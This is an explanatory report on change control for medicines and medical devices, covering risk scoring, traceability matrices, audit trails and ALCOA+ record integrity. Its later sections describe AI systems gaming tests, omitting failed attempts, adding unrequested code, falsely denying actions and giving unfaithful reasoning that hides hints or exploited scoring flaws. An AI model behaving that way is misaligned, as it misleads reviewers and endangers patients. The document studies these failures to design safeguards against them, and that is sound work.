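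Uncertainty here means lack of knowledge about what could go wrong, so a small change can still need a formal assessment. Raising the drying temperature by two degrees may need only a short note for granules the company has made for ten years, but may need a team for a new, heat-sensitive drug. The European Medicines Agency also rules out using a shortage of resources to justify less formality, so a company can't assess each change more lightly because 500 are waiting.

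Device makers have similar freedom. At a meeting on its new inspection process, the FDA (2026) told them that they may use different methods to assess risk in different parts of their quality system, as long as each method suits the risks and they document their decisions.

Subjectivity can enter at every stage, especially when people identify hazards or estimate how likely and how severe they are. The European Medicines Agency traces it to differences in how people perceive risk, poorly defined questions and badly designed scoring scales. A team that asks "Is 60 °C safe?" will get opinions, whereas it could measure how often a full load falls below 1.5 per cent moisture. The agency accepts that companies can't eliminate subjectivity, and its advice on reducing it is general: address bias and assumptions, use the tools properly and rely on data where possible.

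### Why multiplied risk scores can mislead

One of the tools in the guideline is failure mode, effects and criticality analysis. A team lists the ways in which something could fail and scores each one for severity, occurrence and detection. In a common version the scores run from 1 to 10, with 10 the worst, so a high detection score means that the company would probably miss the problem. The team multiplies the three scores and deals with the highest products first. For the hotter dryer, with imaginary scores, the result might look like this:

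| Possible failure | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tablets chip in the bottle | 3 | 7 | 4 | 84 |
| Tablets dissolve too slowly | 6 | 2 | 5 | 60 |
| Heat creates a toxic breakdown product | 10 | 2 | 3 | 60 |

Chipped tablets rank highest, and poisoning ties with slow dissolving. If the company acts only on scores above 80, it will address the chipping but do nothing about the toxic substance.

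The scores put failures in order, but they do not measure how far apart the failures are. Multiplying them treats a fatal poisoning, scored 10, as a little over three times as bad as a chipped tablet, scored 3. Occurrence scores have the same problem. If a 2 stands for one batch in 10,000 and a 4 for one batch in 100, a failure scored 4 is a hundred times as common as one scored 2, but its score is only twice as high.

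Multiplying the scores also magnifies small disagreements. Three scores of 5 give 125. A colleague who scores each scale one point lower gets 64, and one who scores each a point higher gets 216. An author who wants to stay below a limit of 100 therefore only has to be slightly optimistic on each scale.

The European Medicines Agency describes the result of this analysis as a relative score for ranking failures. A company that sets a fixed cut-off is using the score for more than ranking. It can avoid the worst errors by looking at severity first and acting on any failure with a severity rating of 9 or 10, whatever its overall score.

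### A shorter alarm delay on an infusion pump

An infusion pump pushes a drug into a patient's vein at a set rate. If the tube kinks, the pressure in it rises. In this imaginary example, the pump sounds an alarm once the pressure has stayed above a limit for 20 seconds. The delay prevents false alarms when a patient briefly bends an arm. The manufacturer wants to shorten it to 8 seconds. Here are two justifications for the change, with the results that would disprove the stronger one:

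| | Weak justification | Strong justification | What would disprove the strong version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason | "Users have asked for faster alarms." | "In nine incidents last year, patients on a fast-acting heart drug deteriorated during a blockage. Pump logs show that the alarm came 21 seconds after the pressure passed its limit." | Logs showing a different delay |
| Expected result | "The change will improve patient safety." | "In 60 bench tests with a blocked tube, the alarm will sound within 10 seconds of the pressure passing its limit every time." | One slower alarm |
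| Side effects | "The change affects no other function." | "On 2,000 hours of recordings that we did not use to choose the delay, the pump will give no more than 30 false alarms. Only the nurse-call link shares the timer, and we will retest it." | A 31st false alarm, or another function that uses the timer |
| Alternatives | None | "On an earlier 2,000 hours of recordings, a 5-second delay gave 80 false alarms, so we rejected it. Eight seconds gave 24, and the present 20 seconds gave 18." | Different counts when someone reruns the recordings |
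| Reversal | "We will monitor performance." | "If the first 200 pumps average more than 2 false alarms per 100 hours over 60 days, we will restore the 20-second delay." | Nothing yet, but a reviewer can later check whether the company kept its promise |

No test result could disprove most of the weak justification. If false alarms tripled, its author could still say that patient safety had improved because real alarms came sooner. A reviewer could disprove one claim, that no other function is affected, by searching the code and finding the nurse-call link. But the author gives no sign of having searched the code, so the reviewer would have to do the whole search.

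Answering the questions in clause 7.3.9 would add points that even the strong version leaves out. On usability, nurses who hear more false alarms may start to silence them without checking the patient. On devices already delivered, a ward may use both updated and older pumps for several weeks, and a nurse used to the shorter delay could trust an older pump too soon. The manufacturer's earlier risk analysis may also have assumed a 20-second delay when it estimated the harm from a blockage.

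Because the author was specific, a reviewer can find other weaknesses and may still reject the change, but on its merits. The nine incidents do not show that an alarm 12 seconds earlier would have helped those patients. The bench tests measure how quickly the alarm sounds, which is easier to establish than whether it prevents harm. When the pump runs very slowly, pressure may take many minutes to reach the limit, so saving 12 seconds hardly matters. The author also discloses that the new delay produced a third more false alarms than the present one.

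### What makes a justification checkable

A reviewer can check a justification when its author commits in advance to a measurable result, names a rejected alternative and states what would reverse the decision.

Authors have to commit to a measure before they see the results, because afterwards they can usually find one that looks good. The pump maker, for instance, could report faster alarms and leave out the false alarms. The rejected alternative shows that someone made a choice, and it gives the reviewer a comparison to repeat. Authors can cheat by naming an alternative that nobody would have chosen, so the reviewer should ask about the strongest one, which is often to change nothing.

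Stating the conditions for reversing a change makes it harder to explain away a failure. PIC/S expects companies to set criteria in advance but lets them justify a result that misses those criteria. In 2011 the Federal Reserve went further and advised banks to redevelop a model if its results kept falling outside the acceptable range of error. The pump maker's promise is stricter still because it specifies the figure, the period and the action.

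A justification can meet all three conditions and still be poor. A limit of 100 false alarms would be easy to check but useless, because the new delay had produced only 24 in the earlier recordings. Someone who knows hospital wards has to judge how many false alarms nurses can tolerate. The conditions also take work to meet, and a company correcting a spelling mistake in a manual doesn't need to meet them.

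They are more useful when an AI system writes the change, because the bench test gives the same result whether or not the system's stated reasons are the real ones. Evidence about how the change behaves can partly make up for reasoning that nobody can inspect, as with the neural network in a bank.

The system could still weaken that evidence. If it had access to all the recordings, it could try hundreds of delays, keep one that passes and present the known result as a prediction. A person could do the same, but more slowly. The company should keep the second set of recordings where the system can't read it, and store the prediction before anyone runs the test. In 2011, the Federal Reserve asked banks for a similar separation, telling them to compare a model's forecasts with outcomes from a period that the developers had not used to build the model.

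## Linking each change to its test evidence

In its justification, the pump maker said that the alarm would sound within 10 seconds and that only the nurse-call link shared the alarm's timer. To check the second claim, a reviewer has to know which parts of the pump depend on the timer and which tests cover them. Device makers keep this information in a traceability matrix, a table that links each requirement to the part of the design that meets it and the test that shows it is met.

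### What goes into the matrix

A row starts with a user need in words a nurse would recognise, for example that staff must find out quickly when a patient's drug stops flowing. "Quickly" is too vague to test, so engineers turn the need into a testable requirement, called a design input. Here the requirement is that the alarm sounds once the pressure has stayed above its limit for 20 seconds. The design output is what the engineers produce to meet that requirement, such as a drawing, a component specification or, in this case, a timer in the software.

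An engineer verifies the timer against the design input by blocking the tube and timing the alarm. Observers validate the finished pump against the user need by watching nurses work a simulated shift and checking whether they reach the patient in time. A pump can pass verification and fail validation, for instance if its alarm sounds on time but at a pitch that nurses can't hear over a ventilator.

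The last column names the risk that the requirement helps to control, so anyone who wants to drop or loosen a test can see which patients the test protects.

Engineers read the matrix in both directions. In forward tracing, they start from the requirements and check that each one has a design output and a test. In backward tracing, they start from the design and check that each part has a requirement that explains it. NASA's software handbook recommends forward tracing so that teams don't overlook a requirement, and backward tracing so that they don't build functions without a justification. Suppose an engineer finds code that mutes the pump's alarm for the first 30 seconds after start-up, and no requirement mentions it. Someone has to find out before release whether the code serves a purpose that nobody wrote down or is left over from a trial.

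NASA lost its $327 million Mars Climate Orbiter because a supporting program produced imperial units when the mission's requirements specified metric ones. Niu, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *TVR*, blame the loss on a lack of end-to-end traceability. A traceability matrix would have helped only if the test linked to that requirement had checked the units.

### What the standards require

Clause 7.3.2 of ISO 13485 requires manufacturers to document, when planning a design, how they will trace design outputs to design inputs. Clauses 7.3.6 and 7.3.7 require plans for verification and validation that include acceptance criteria and, where appropriate, a reason for the sample size. Manufacturers usually comply by using a traceability matrix, though the standard doesn't require one. Elsewhere in ISO 13485, "traceability" means tracking components and finished products, so a company could know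 which hospital received each pump without knowing which test covers the pump's alarm.

IEC 62304, the international standard for medical device software, is more specific. Mc Caffery, Casey and colleagues, in *Medical Device Software Traceability*, set out the main duties in its 2006 edition:

- The development plan must address traceability between system requirements, software requirements, system tests and the risk controls in the software.
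- The manufacturer must verify that software requirements trace to system requirements or another source, and that system test procedures trace to software requirements.
- The manufacturer must be able to trace each change request, problem report and approval.
- For software hazards, the manufacturer must document the links from the hazardous situation to the software item, its specific cause, the risk control and the verification of that control, as appropriate.

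For the pump, the hazardous situation might be a blocked tube with no alarm. The software item is the alarm program, and the cause is a timer that fails to start. The risk control is a second program that watches the timer, and the verification is a test in which an engineer disables the timer. An annex to the standard adds that it is especially important after maintenance to check that a software change has not weakened the risk controls. Mc Caffery and colleagues found little guidance on how companies should do this in practice.

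### A matrix for the infusion pump

The values below are invented. The matrix shows the pump before the change, with T for verification tests and V for validation studies.

| Row | User need | Design input | Design output | Verification | Validation | Risk controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Learn quickly of a blockage | Alarm after 20 seconds of high pressure | Alarm timer | T1: 60 blocked-tube tests, alarm within 22 seconds | V1: nurses respond in a simulated ward | Patient goes without the drug |
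| 2 | Few false alarms | At most 30 in 2,000 hours | Alarm timer, pressure filter | T2: replay of recordings | V1 | Staff silence alarms without checking |
| 3 | Get help when nobody is at the bedside | Call the nurses' station if nobody answers the alarm for 20 seconds | Alarm timer, nurse-call link | T3: unanswered alarm, call after 18 to 22 seconds | V2: nurses respond from the station | Nobody hears the alarm |
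| 4 | Alarm at the right pressure | Measure pressure to within 5 per cent | Pressure sensor | T4: comparison with a reference gauge | V1 | Late or missing alarm |
| 5 | Find out later what happened | Log the start and end of every alarm | Event log | | V3: technicians reconstruct an incident | Faults recur unnoticed |
| 6 | Move a patient without stopping the drug | Run for 4 hours on battery | Battery | T5: pump runs until the battery is empty | V4: nurses move a patient between wards | Drug stops during the move |

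The company now changes the requirement in row 1 from 20 seconds to 8, so every link in the row may be out of date. Engineers must reset the timer and lower the pass limit in T1 from 22 seconds to 10. If they forget to lower the limit, a pump with the old delay will still pass.

Rows 2 and 3 keep their wording, but both depend on the alarm timer, so their links are in doubt too. The shorter delay will probably cause more false alarms. The software also uses the timer to count how long an alarm has gone unanswered, so the nurses' station would now get a call after 8 seconds instead of 20. T3 would catch this, provided that someone runs it. The company therefore has this work to do:

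- Rewrite T1 with the new limit and run it.
- Run T2 on the recordings that nobody used to choose the delay.
- Give the nurse-call link its own 20-second timer, then run T3.
- Repeat V1 and V2, because nurses will hear alarms at different times and perhaps more often.

T4 and T5 can stand, since neither the sensor nor the battery has changed.

Row 5 of the matrix has no verification test, so nobody has shown that the log records every alarm. This matters more now because the company will count false alarms from the log when it decides whether to restore the old delay.

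The table can also be missing a whole row, which leaves no empty cell to show the omission. The time in row 1 starts only when the pressure passes its limit, and no requirement covers the wait before that, which is long when the pump runs slowly. Someone who knows about slow infusions has to notice that this requirement is missing.

### Evidence that links help

Mäder and Egyed (2015), in *Do developers benefit from requirements traceability*, gave 71 people real maintenance tasks on two software projects that others had written. The participants did half the tasks with trace links and half without. They sketched their solutions on paper, so the results depended less on programming skill. With links, they worked 24 per cent faster on average and produced 50 per cent more correct solutions.

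These effects are large, but the experiment measured the benefit of having links, not the effort of making them. The participants were also working on unfamiliar code, where links probably help most. Code written by an AI system is similarly unfamiliar to the person reviewing it.

Rempel and Mäder then looked at whether links affect defects in 24 medium to large open-source projects, as summarised in *Grand Challenges of Traceability* (2017). They measured how well the existing links supported four development activities and compared this with the number of defects in each component. For three of the four activities, components with more complete links tended to have fewer defects. Careful teams may both maintain links and write better code, so this doesn't show that the links prevented the defects.

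Companies often link changes to test evidence badly, even in documents for a regulator. Mäder, Jones and colleagues (2013), in *Strategic Traceability for Safety-Critical Projects*, examined ten submissions to the FDA and found nine widespread problems that made it harder for reviewers to judge safety promptly. According to Rempel (2016), in *Continuous Assessment of Software Traceability*, all ten manufacturers had tried to follow the agency's guidance on traceability, yet almost all the submissions had serious deficiencies. Some links were missing, some were redundant, and others joined items at the wrong level of detail, as when a whole chapter of requirements is linked to a whole set of tests. The sample is small and more than a decade old, but the manufacturers prepared these documents for a regulator, and their internal ones were probably no better.

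Outside regulated industries, a company may have no links between requirements and tests. *When Traceability Goes Awry* (2022) describes how researchers went to a large telecommunications company to help with its software quality, but could not go ahead as planned because these basic links did not exist. An article in the trade magazine 24x7 attributes some device recalls to similar gaps, including changes that companies released without updating their design controls. The article's claim that better links could have prevented the failures is plausible, but examples of recalls alone can't establish it.

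### Links proposed by language models

Keeping links up to date takes a lot of work. Niu and colleagues' industrial partner spends several weeks a year checking them by hand, and *R2Code* (2026) describes links in changing software as often missing, outdated or inconsistent. Researchers have therefore tried using language models to find and repair links.

Researchers measure a model's proposed links by precision, the share that are correct, and recall, the share of all correct links that the model finds. Recall matters more for an impact assessment because a missed link can leave a side effect untested, while a false link only makes the company run an unnecessary test.

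Models have done well at checking existing links in one narrow setting. Niu and colleagues gave them pairs of requirements for a car's fault codes, along with similar pairs that people had already labelled. The models judged 98.87 per cent of 2,132 pairs correctly, and 97.13 per cent when the labelled examples did not include the same kind of wording. They also identified 502 missing links with 85.5 per cent accuracy. All the requirements came from one automotive system, concerned two types of fault and followed four patterns of wording.

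Finding links in more varied documents is much harder. *Multimodal Requirements Traceability Link Recovery in Industrial Settings* (Huang, Hayashi and colleagues, 2026) tested a method on Japanese requirements that included diagrams and screen images. The method found 49 of the 171 true links, a recall of 29 per cent, while an earlier text-only method found just 17. The new method proposed about 145 links in all, so its precision was 34 per cent. On six public collections of text requirements, it reached 41 per cent precision and 36 per cent recall.

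Huang and colleagues used open-weight models on their own hardware because they could not send the company's documents to an outside service. A frontier model might judge the links better, but much of the problem lay in the search that came before. For each requirement, a search program selected up to eight likely matches, and the model saw only those. On the documents the researchers used to tune the method, the search missed half of the true links.

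In *Large Language Models for Requirements Engineering* (2026), frontier models did better on a different task, matching a software project's goals and issues with discussions in its chat system. When the models reasoned step by step, an average of 73 per cent of their top five suggestions for each goal were correct. ChatGPT reached 91 per cent for issues. But precision among the top five doesn't measure how many correct links the models missed.

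*TraceLLM* (2026) favours recall and leaves a person to check the proposed links. Recall is the right priority for an impact assessment, but checking the proposed links exposes only the false ones. In the Japanese documents, a careful reviewer could have removed the 96 false links but would not have found the 122 links that the method missed.

### How a full matrix can mislead

Many teams fill in the matrix just before release. Rempel describes traceability as often an afterthought, and the mistakes people make in it often go undetected. By the end of a project, the person filling in the matrix has a deadline and a list of finished tests, and can put the closest match in each empty cell. Someone who saw the gap in row 5 in March might have written a log test, but in November they may just enter the number of an old test.

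The remedy is to require the link when someone makes the change. *ReqToCode* (2026) describes an approach in which developers write links to requirements into the code and tests, and the compiler, the program that turns code into runnable software, checks them. If someone changes a requirement, developers first get warnings about the affected links, and later can't build the software until they have dealt with those links. This keeps developers from forgetting a link, though they can still confirm one without thinking about it.

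A link may also point to a test that would pass whatever the code did. Suppose T1 reads the expected delay from the same settings file as the pump. If an engineer types 80 instead of 8, the pump waits 80 seconds, and T1 passes because it checks for 80 seconds.

An engineer can find such tests by breaking the requirement on purpose. The engineer takes a copy of the new software, sets the delay back to 20 seconds, changes nothing else and runs T1. If T1 passes, it is not evidence for the 8-second requirement. If it fails, the engineer checks that it failed because the alarm was late, not because the program crashed. In the automated version, called mutation testing, a program makes many small changes to the code, one at a time, and counts how many the tests catch. Some of these changes don't affect behaviour, so a person has to look at the ones the tests miss.

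Whether a test catches the break also depends on the size of the break. With a delay of 9 seconds, the pump would violate its requirement but pass T1, which allows 10. The company has to decide whether it can accept that margin. Checking validation studies this way is more expensive, but the company could include one pump with a slow alarm in the simulated ward and see whether the observers notice.

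Managers may also mistake the number of filled cells for coverage. Five of the pump's six rows, or 83 per cent, have a verification test, and any test at all in row 5 would raise the figure to 100. Yet all 60 runs of T1 may have used the same tube at the same flow rate. If the requirement has to hold for two kinds of tube at three flow rates, those runs would cover only one of the six combinations.

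A better method is to list the conditions under which each requirement must hold, then count only those where a test failed after someone broke the requirement. This takes much more work than counting cells, so a company might start with the requirements whose failure could kill a patient.

### When an AI system writes both the change and the test

An AI system that misreads a requirement can build the same mistake into the code and the test. For the pump, it might write code that restarts the 8-second count whenever the pressure dips below the limit, even for an instant, and a test that holds the pressure steady. The test would pass, but on a ward the patient moves, the pressure fluctuates and the alarm may never sound. The matrix would still show a requirement, a design output and a successful test.

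The matrix therefore needs to record who or what wrote each test and which version of the requirement it covers. For changes that carry serious risks, a person should set the expected results before the AI system writes any code, and the system should not be able to edit them. For other changes, a second AI system could write the test from the requirement, without seeing the code. This is weaker protection, especially if both systems run on the same model, because they may misread the requirement in the same way.

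When a requirement changes, the old software can also serve as a deliberate break without extra work. The new T1 should fail on the old software, which waits 20 seconds, and pass on the new version. If it passes on both, it doesn't test the change. T2 and T3 should pass on both versions because their requirements haven't changed. If the AI system has edited or deleted either of them, a person should see the original test and decide whether to accept the edit or deletion. Someone other than the system should also choose any further breaks, because the system could pick only those that its tests catch.

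Backward tracing also becomes more important, because AI systems sometimes add functions that nobody requested. In *Citation Discipline in Spec-Driven Development*, Panda (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GLM-5-turbo write programs for 70 tasks. In one version of the experiment, the models also had to cite a numbered requirement on every significant line. Panda then planted unrequested additions in some of the programs, and the altered programs all passed the functional tests. A checker that compared the citations with the list of requirements caught 86 per cent of the additions in Claude's code and 88 per cent in GLM's, with no false alarms.

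Those rates are weak evidence about additions that an AI system makes by itself, because Panda had given the planted lines requirement numbers that did not exist. A system that adds an unwanted function could cite a real requirement, and the check would accept it. A stricter check is to delete the function and run the tests for the cited requirement. If all the tests still pass, either the function does nothing for that requirement or the tests are too weak to show what it does, and a person has to find out which.

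The company also needs a list of affected rows that doesn't depend on the AI system's list. A program can record which code each test runs and mark every row whose tests run the changed code. For the pump, it would mark rows 1, 2 and 3 because T1, T2 and T3 all run the alarm timer, even if the AI system had listed only row 1.

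## Keeping records trustworthy when a machine writes them

A justification, a test result or a row in a traceability matrix is useful only if it is true. An AI system that makes a change can also write most of the file about it, and a made-up result may look just like a real one. For decades, drug regulators have dealt with false records written by people, and they judge a record by a list of qualities known as ALCOA+.

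### Where the list came from

In *Data Quality and the Origin of ALCOA*, Woollen (2010) recalls that he came up with the acronym in the early 1990s, when he suddenly had to give many talks for the FDA. He borrowed the aluminium company's name as a shortcut on a slide to help him remember five points: attributable, legible, contemporaneous, original and accurate. He traces the ideas to the FDA's 1978 rules for laboratory studies, which tell staff to record data "directly, promptly, and legibly in ink" and to sign and date each entry.

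The plus sign in ALCOA+ refers to four words that regulators added later: complete, consistent, enduring and available. The MHRA, the British medicines regulator, wrote in its 2018 guidance that it expects the same of companies whether they use ALCOA or ALCOA+. FDA investigators also apply the original five words when they inspect device makers, according to Informa Pharma Intelligence's *Keep 'ALCOA' In Mind To Ensure Quality Data Integrity* (2017).

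Each word rules out a familiar way of falsifying or losing a record:

| Quality | What the record must do | Abuse it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Attributable | Show who made each entry and where the data came from | Analysts share a login, so nobody can tell who deleted a result |
| Legible | Stay readable, with the old entry visible after a correction | Someone writes over a failing figure |
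| Contemporaneous | Date from the time of the work | Staff fill in a week of temperature checks on Friday |
| Original | Be the first recording or a true copy | An analyst copies the good figures onto a clean form and bins the first sheet |
| Accurate | Match what happened | An operator enters a weight without using the scales |
| Complete | Include every result, also the failures | A laboratory repeats a test until it passes and files only the pass |
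| Consistent | Agree with other records and keep events in order | A test ends before its sample arrives |
| Enduring | Last as long as anyone may need it | Results sit on a note that someone throws away |
| Available | Reach a reviewer or inspector on request | The file is "in storage" whenever an inspector asks |

In 2013 the American arm of Ranbaxy, an Indian maker of generic drugs, pleaded guilty to charges that included making false statements to the FDA, as part of a $500 million settlement. Some of the statements concerned stability tests, in which a company stores a drug and tests it every few months to find out how long it keeps. According to the Justice Department, Ranbaxy had tested some batches weeks or months after the dates it reported. It had also run some tests on the same day, or within days of each other, that should have been months apart. Even if the laboratory measured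 every sample correctly, the results could not show how the drug had changed over time, because the dates were false.

### Audit trails and the European drafts

When an analyst corrects a paper form, the crossed-out figure stays visible. A computer can replace a figure without keeping the old one, so regulators ask for an audit trail, an automatic log of who created, changed or deleted a record and when. The American rule, quoted in AVEVA's *Audit trail* (2025), requires the log to be secure and time-stamped. A change must not hide the earlier entry, and the company must keep the log at least as long as the record.

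The EU is revising its GMP guide. The current Annex 11, on computerised systems, dates from 2011 and only requires companies to consider an audit trail based on risk. According to ProPharma's *Annex 11 2011 Version vs. Annex 11 2025 Draft Version* (2025), the draft would make audit trails mandatory for systems that control processes or manage data. The system would prompt users for a reason whenever they changed data, users could not switch the log off unnoticed, and independent staff would review it. NSF's *Revised EU- PIC/S GMP on Documentation, Computer Systems and AI* (2025) notes that the draft of Chapter 4, on documentation, covers data integrity throughout.

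Neither draft is final, so the 2011 versions still apply to companies. Consultation closed on 7 October 2025, and the European Medicines Agency's *The 3-year work plan for the Inspectors Working Group* (2026) sets a target of the last quarter of 2026 for sending final texts to the European Commission. Pharmaceutical Online's *How Roche Is Building A Unified Data Governance Launchpad* still described both drafts as works in progress on 25 November 2026.

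ISPE (2025), an association of pharmaceutical engineers, objected to the requirement to give a reason for each change. Staff who maintain a database of side effects update it constantly as new reports arrive, and ISPE argued that the reason for each update is obvious. It also objected to the rule on independent reviewers, because laboratory supervisors and quality staff often review audit trails and are closely involved in testing and release. The FDA's 2018 guidance assigns audit trail review to whoever reviews the rest of the record.

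ISPE's objection to requiring constant reasons becomes stronger when an AI system makes the entries. If a tired employee has to give 300 reasons a day, they will type "update" each time, and a reviewer can see that the word means nothing. But an AI system will write 300 different, well-phrased reasons, and the reviewer can't easily tell which of them matter. For routine entries, a link to the report that prompted the update is better evidence than a written reason.

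### What to keep when an AI system writes the justification

Suppose an AI system proposes raising the drying temperature to 60 °C and writes the justification. Pharmastate Academy's *Data Integrity* defines "attributable" in a way that allows the originator of a record to be a person or a computer system, so the AI system can be named as the author. But its product name isn't enough, because a supplier can change the model behind that name. The company also needs to record the exact model version, the instructions, documents and data it was given, and the person or agent that assigned the task. If one agent passed the task to another, the record should trace the chain back to a person.

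The AI system also needs its own account. The draft Annex 11 would let people share an account only for reading. If an AI agent works through an engineer's login, the audit trail will list the engineer as the author of entries she may never have seen.

Dates matter more now that an AI system can produce a year of convincing laboratory notes in a minute. As with the pump maker's prediction, the company should store the reasons before the test, on a server whose clock the AI system can't change. Companies with several sites should also record the time zone. *Draft Annex 11, Section 13*, a practitioner's commentary, points out that without it, a signature at one site can appear to come before an event that it actually followed.

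For an AI system, the original record is the raw log of its instructions, the files it opened, the commands it ran and the results. The justification is a summary of that log. A reviewer who reads that three trial batches passed should be able to open the laboratory results. The raw log may be thousands of lines long, which makes it technically legible but impractical to read, so each claim in the summary should link to the lines that support it.

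A complete record includes the attempts that failed. In *Scientific Misconduct*, Woollen and El Hage (2001) told FDA audiences that falsification includes acts of omission, and an AI system's record can omit a great many failed attempts. Suppose a worthless change has a 5 per cent chance of passing a test by luck. If the system tries 20 worthless versions, and luck affects each test separately, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent. With 100 versions it is over 99 per cent. A reviewer who sees only the version that passed would think the chance of a lucky pass was 5 per cent. The justification for a change should therefore include the number of attempts, and the file should contain all their results.

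Records also have to outlast the model. A supplier may withdraw the version that wrote the change, and then nobody can repeat the work. The supplier's logs may also disappear before a drug company is allowed to discard its records, so the company should keep its own copy.

The software around the AI system, rather than the AI system itself, should write the log. That software can record each command as it happens, and the AI system should have no permission to edit the record. In October 2026 OpenAI reported that one of its agents had falsely denied taking an action, which is a good reason to prefer such logs to an agent's own account.

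### A reason can be true of the change and false about its author

Good logs settle what an AI system did. They don't settle whether it has given an accurate account of why.

Suppose an AI system proposes cutting the infusion pump's alarm delay from 20 seconds to 8, and writes that it chose 8 seconds because that delay gives a prompt alarm with few false ones. Tests confirm both effects. But the request included an engineer's remark that "8 is probably about right", and if the engineer had written 12, the system would have proposed 12 and defended it just as well. Its explanation is accurate about the effects of the 8-second delay but false about why it chose that delay.

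Researchers call an explanation faithful if it accurately represents the process that led to the answer. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) distinguishes between two ways to fail, which are giving a reason that played no part in the answer and leaving out something that did. The system in the pump example failed in both ways.

The question applies especially to reasoning models, which write out their working, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. This text may be an accurate record of how the model reached its answer, as readers naturally assume, but the model generates it like any other text, and nothing in that process guarantees that it matches the model's internal computation.

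### How often models leave out what influenced them

In the usual experiment, researchers give a model a multiple-choice question, then the same question with a hint that points to one of the answers. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the hint probably caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the chain of thought mentions the hint.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 questions containing hints, and checked whether the models' explanations mentioned the hints that had changed their answers. Some hints were remarks about what a professor thought, and others were answers hidden in the question's formatting or data. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude mentioned it in 25 per cent of cases on average and DeepSeek-R1 in 39 per cent. Explanations that left out the hint were longer on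 average than those that mentioned it.

Another of their experiments is closer to the work of an AI system that writes changes. The researchers trained models in six settings where a flaw in the scoring rewarded a wrong answer if it matched a planted hint. The models learned to exploit the flaw in more than 99 per cent of cases, but in five of the six settings they mentioned it less than 2 per cent of the time. A system that had learned to satisfy a weak test this way could justify its change without mentioning the test's weakness.

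Chua and Evans reported more encouraging results in *Are DeepSeek R1 and Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025). DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged the influence of a hint 59 per cent of the time, against 7 per cent for a DeepSeek model not trained to reason at length. *Lie to Me* (2026) notes that they tested only one kind of hint, which appeals to the model's tendency to agree with people, on one set of exam questions. That may help explain why DeepSeek-R1 scored only 39 per cent in the other experiment. Its faithfulness depends on the task and the hint, so a single percentage can't describe it.

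These models also date from early 2025 or before, so the rates can't be carried over to the systems companies use now. But the reason the models didn't mention hints they had used may still apply. A model can use a hint in a multiple-choice question without writing anything down. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews work from 2025 reporting that a model's reasoning tends to be more faithful when it needs the written working to reach the answer. If so, the chain of thought should be more informative about a complicated repair to a large program than about the choice of a single number, such as 8 seconds, which a model can pick without working anything out.

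Researchers have also altered the reasoning itself by cutting it short, inserting a mistake, rewording it or replacing it with meaningless filler, as *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) describes. If inserting a mistake doesn't change the answer, the model probably wasn't relying on that step. Boppana and colleagues (2026), cited in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, found that models can go on writing long after they have settled on an answer, and a reader would take that text for deliberation.

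A company can't see inside the model either, but it can adapt the hint experiment. It could run the pump task 20 times with the engineer's remark and 20 times without it. If the system picks 8 seconds in 19 of the first runs and only 4 of the others, the remark mattered, whatever the stated reason. The company can also test the stated reasons. *Position* (2026) describes a method in which researchers change the factors presented as decisive in a model's reasoning and check whether its answer changes as that reasoning implies. If false alarms were the stated reason, the system should choose a different delay when the recordings contain far more of them. These checks cost little to run, but they only cover influences that somebody thought of. They also require the old model version and its full instructions, which is another reason to keep both.

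The text in the change file is a further problem because the AI system usually writes it last, for a reader. *Lie to Me* cites a finding that a model's internal reasoning may be more faithful than the answer it shows. The company should therefore keep the chain of thought where the supplier makes it available. An investigator can use it for leads, but it should not count as proof of why the system acted.

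### When good reasons are enough

Some reviewers will not care why the system chose 8 seconds, and they have a case, because their job is to decide whether the pump is safe with the new delay. Mathematicians check a proof without asking what made its author think of it, and people are not always candid or correct about their own motives either. If the alarm sounds on time and is rarely false, it makes no difference to the patient that an engineer's remark prompted the number. On this view, a justification only has to be a sound argument for the change.

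This is right when others can test every claim that matters and the tests cover the conditions in which the product will be used. The bench tests and the unseen recordings meet that standard for much of the pump change. A reviewer would have grounds to approve it even without the system's account of how it reached its decision.

It's less convincing when the reviewer has no separate test and relies on the reasoning. Sachin Bhandari, a compliance consultant, gives an example in Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*. A European drug company used an AI tool to rate the risk of deviations from procedure. Each rating looked reasonable, and the quality team approved them all. A later review found that the tool had rated every deviation from one site as medium or low.

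The tool was trained on data from a factory that made sterile products, but this site did packaging. When the tool didn't find words such as "sterile", it gave a lower rating, so it repeatedly rated some deviations "medium" that should have been high. Each "medium" was plausible on its own, so nobody could have seen the problem in a single record. The company found it by comparing several months of ratings, and now requires a formal change and an assessment before anyone uses the tool at a site it was not trained on.

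The cause of a decision therefore matters when it will also affect later decisions. If a stray remark can determine the alarm delay, another may determine a dose limit next month, when the tests are weaker. The cause also matters when the system chose which evidence to show, because a reviewer can test only the claims the system included in the file. And after a failure, the company needs to know what caused the change so it can prevent another failure. Restoring the 20-second delay would not stop the system from following another stray remark.

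A justification from an AI system should therefore keep the two kinds of reason apart. The first part gives the case for the change and links each claim to a test that someone else can repeat. The second part contains the logs, the instructions and the system's own account of its choice, with that account marked as unverified. The reviewer bases the decision on the first part. If a claim there has no test and seems convincing only because the system explained it well, the reviewer should ask for a test or find an independent reason to accept it.

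## Who approves a change and what the signature means

Once the reasons and test results are on file, someone has to sign for the decision, and the signature protects patients or borrowers only if the signer could have refused. European medicines law requires one qualified person to sign for each batch, American drug law gives the authority to a department, and bank supervisors expect several people to share the work.

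### The Qualified Person

A company needs a Qualified Person to get a licence to make medicines in the European Union. This named individual must certify each batch before release. *Directive 2001/83/EC* (European Parliament and Council, 2001) sets the entry requirements for the role. Candidates normally need a university course of at least four years in pharmacy, medicine, veterinary medicine, chemistry, pharmaceutical chemistry and technology, or biology. The course must cover twelve basic subjects, including microbiology and toxicology. Candidates also need two years' experience of analysing and testing medicines at a licensed manufacturer, or less if their degree took longer.

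The Qualified Person must ensure that the company made and checked each batch in line with national law and the product's licence, then certify this in a register. The company must keep the register available to inspectors for at least five years. The European Commission's *Annex 16* (2015), the part of the EU's GMP guide on batch release, requires each batch to stay at the factory or travel under quarantine to another approved site until the Qualified Person certifies it.

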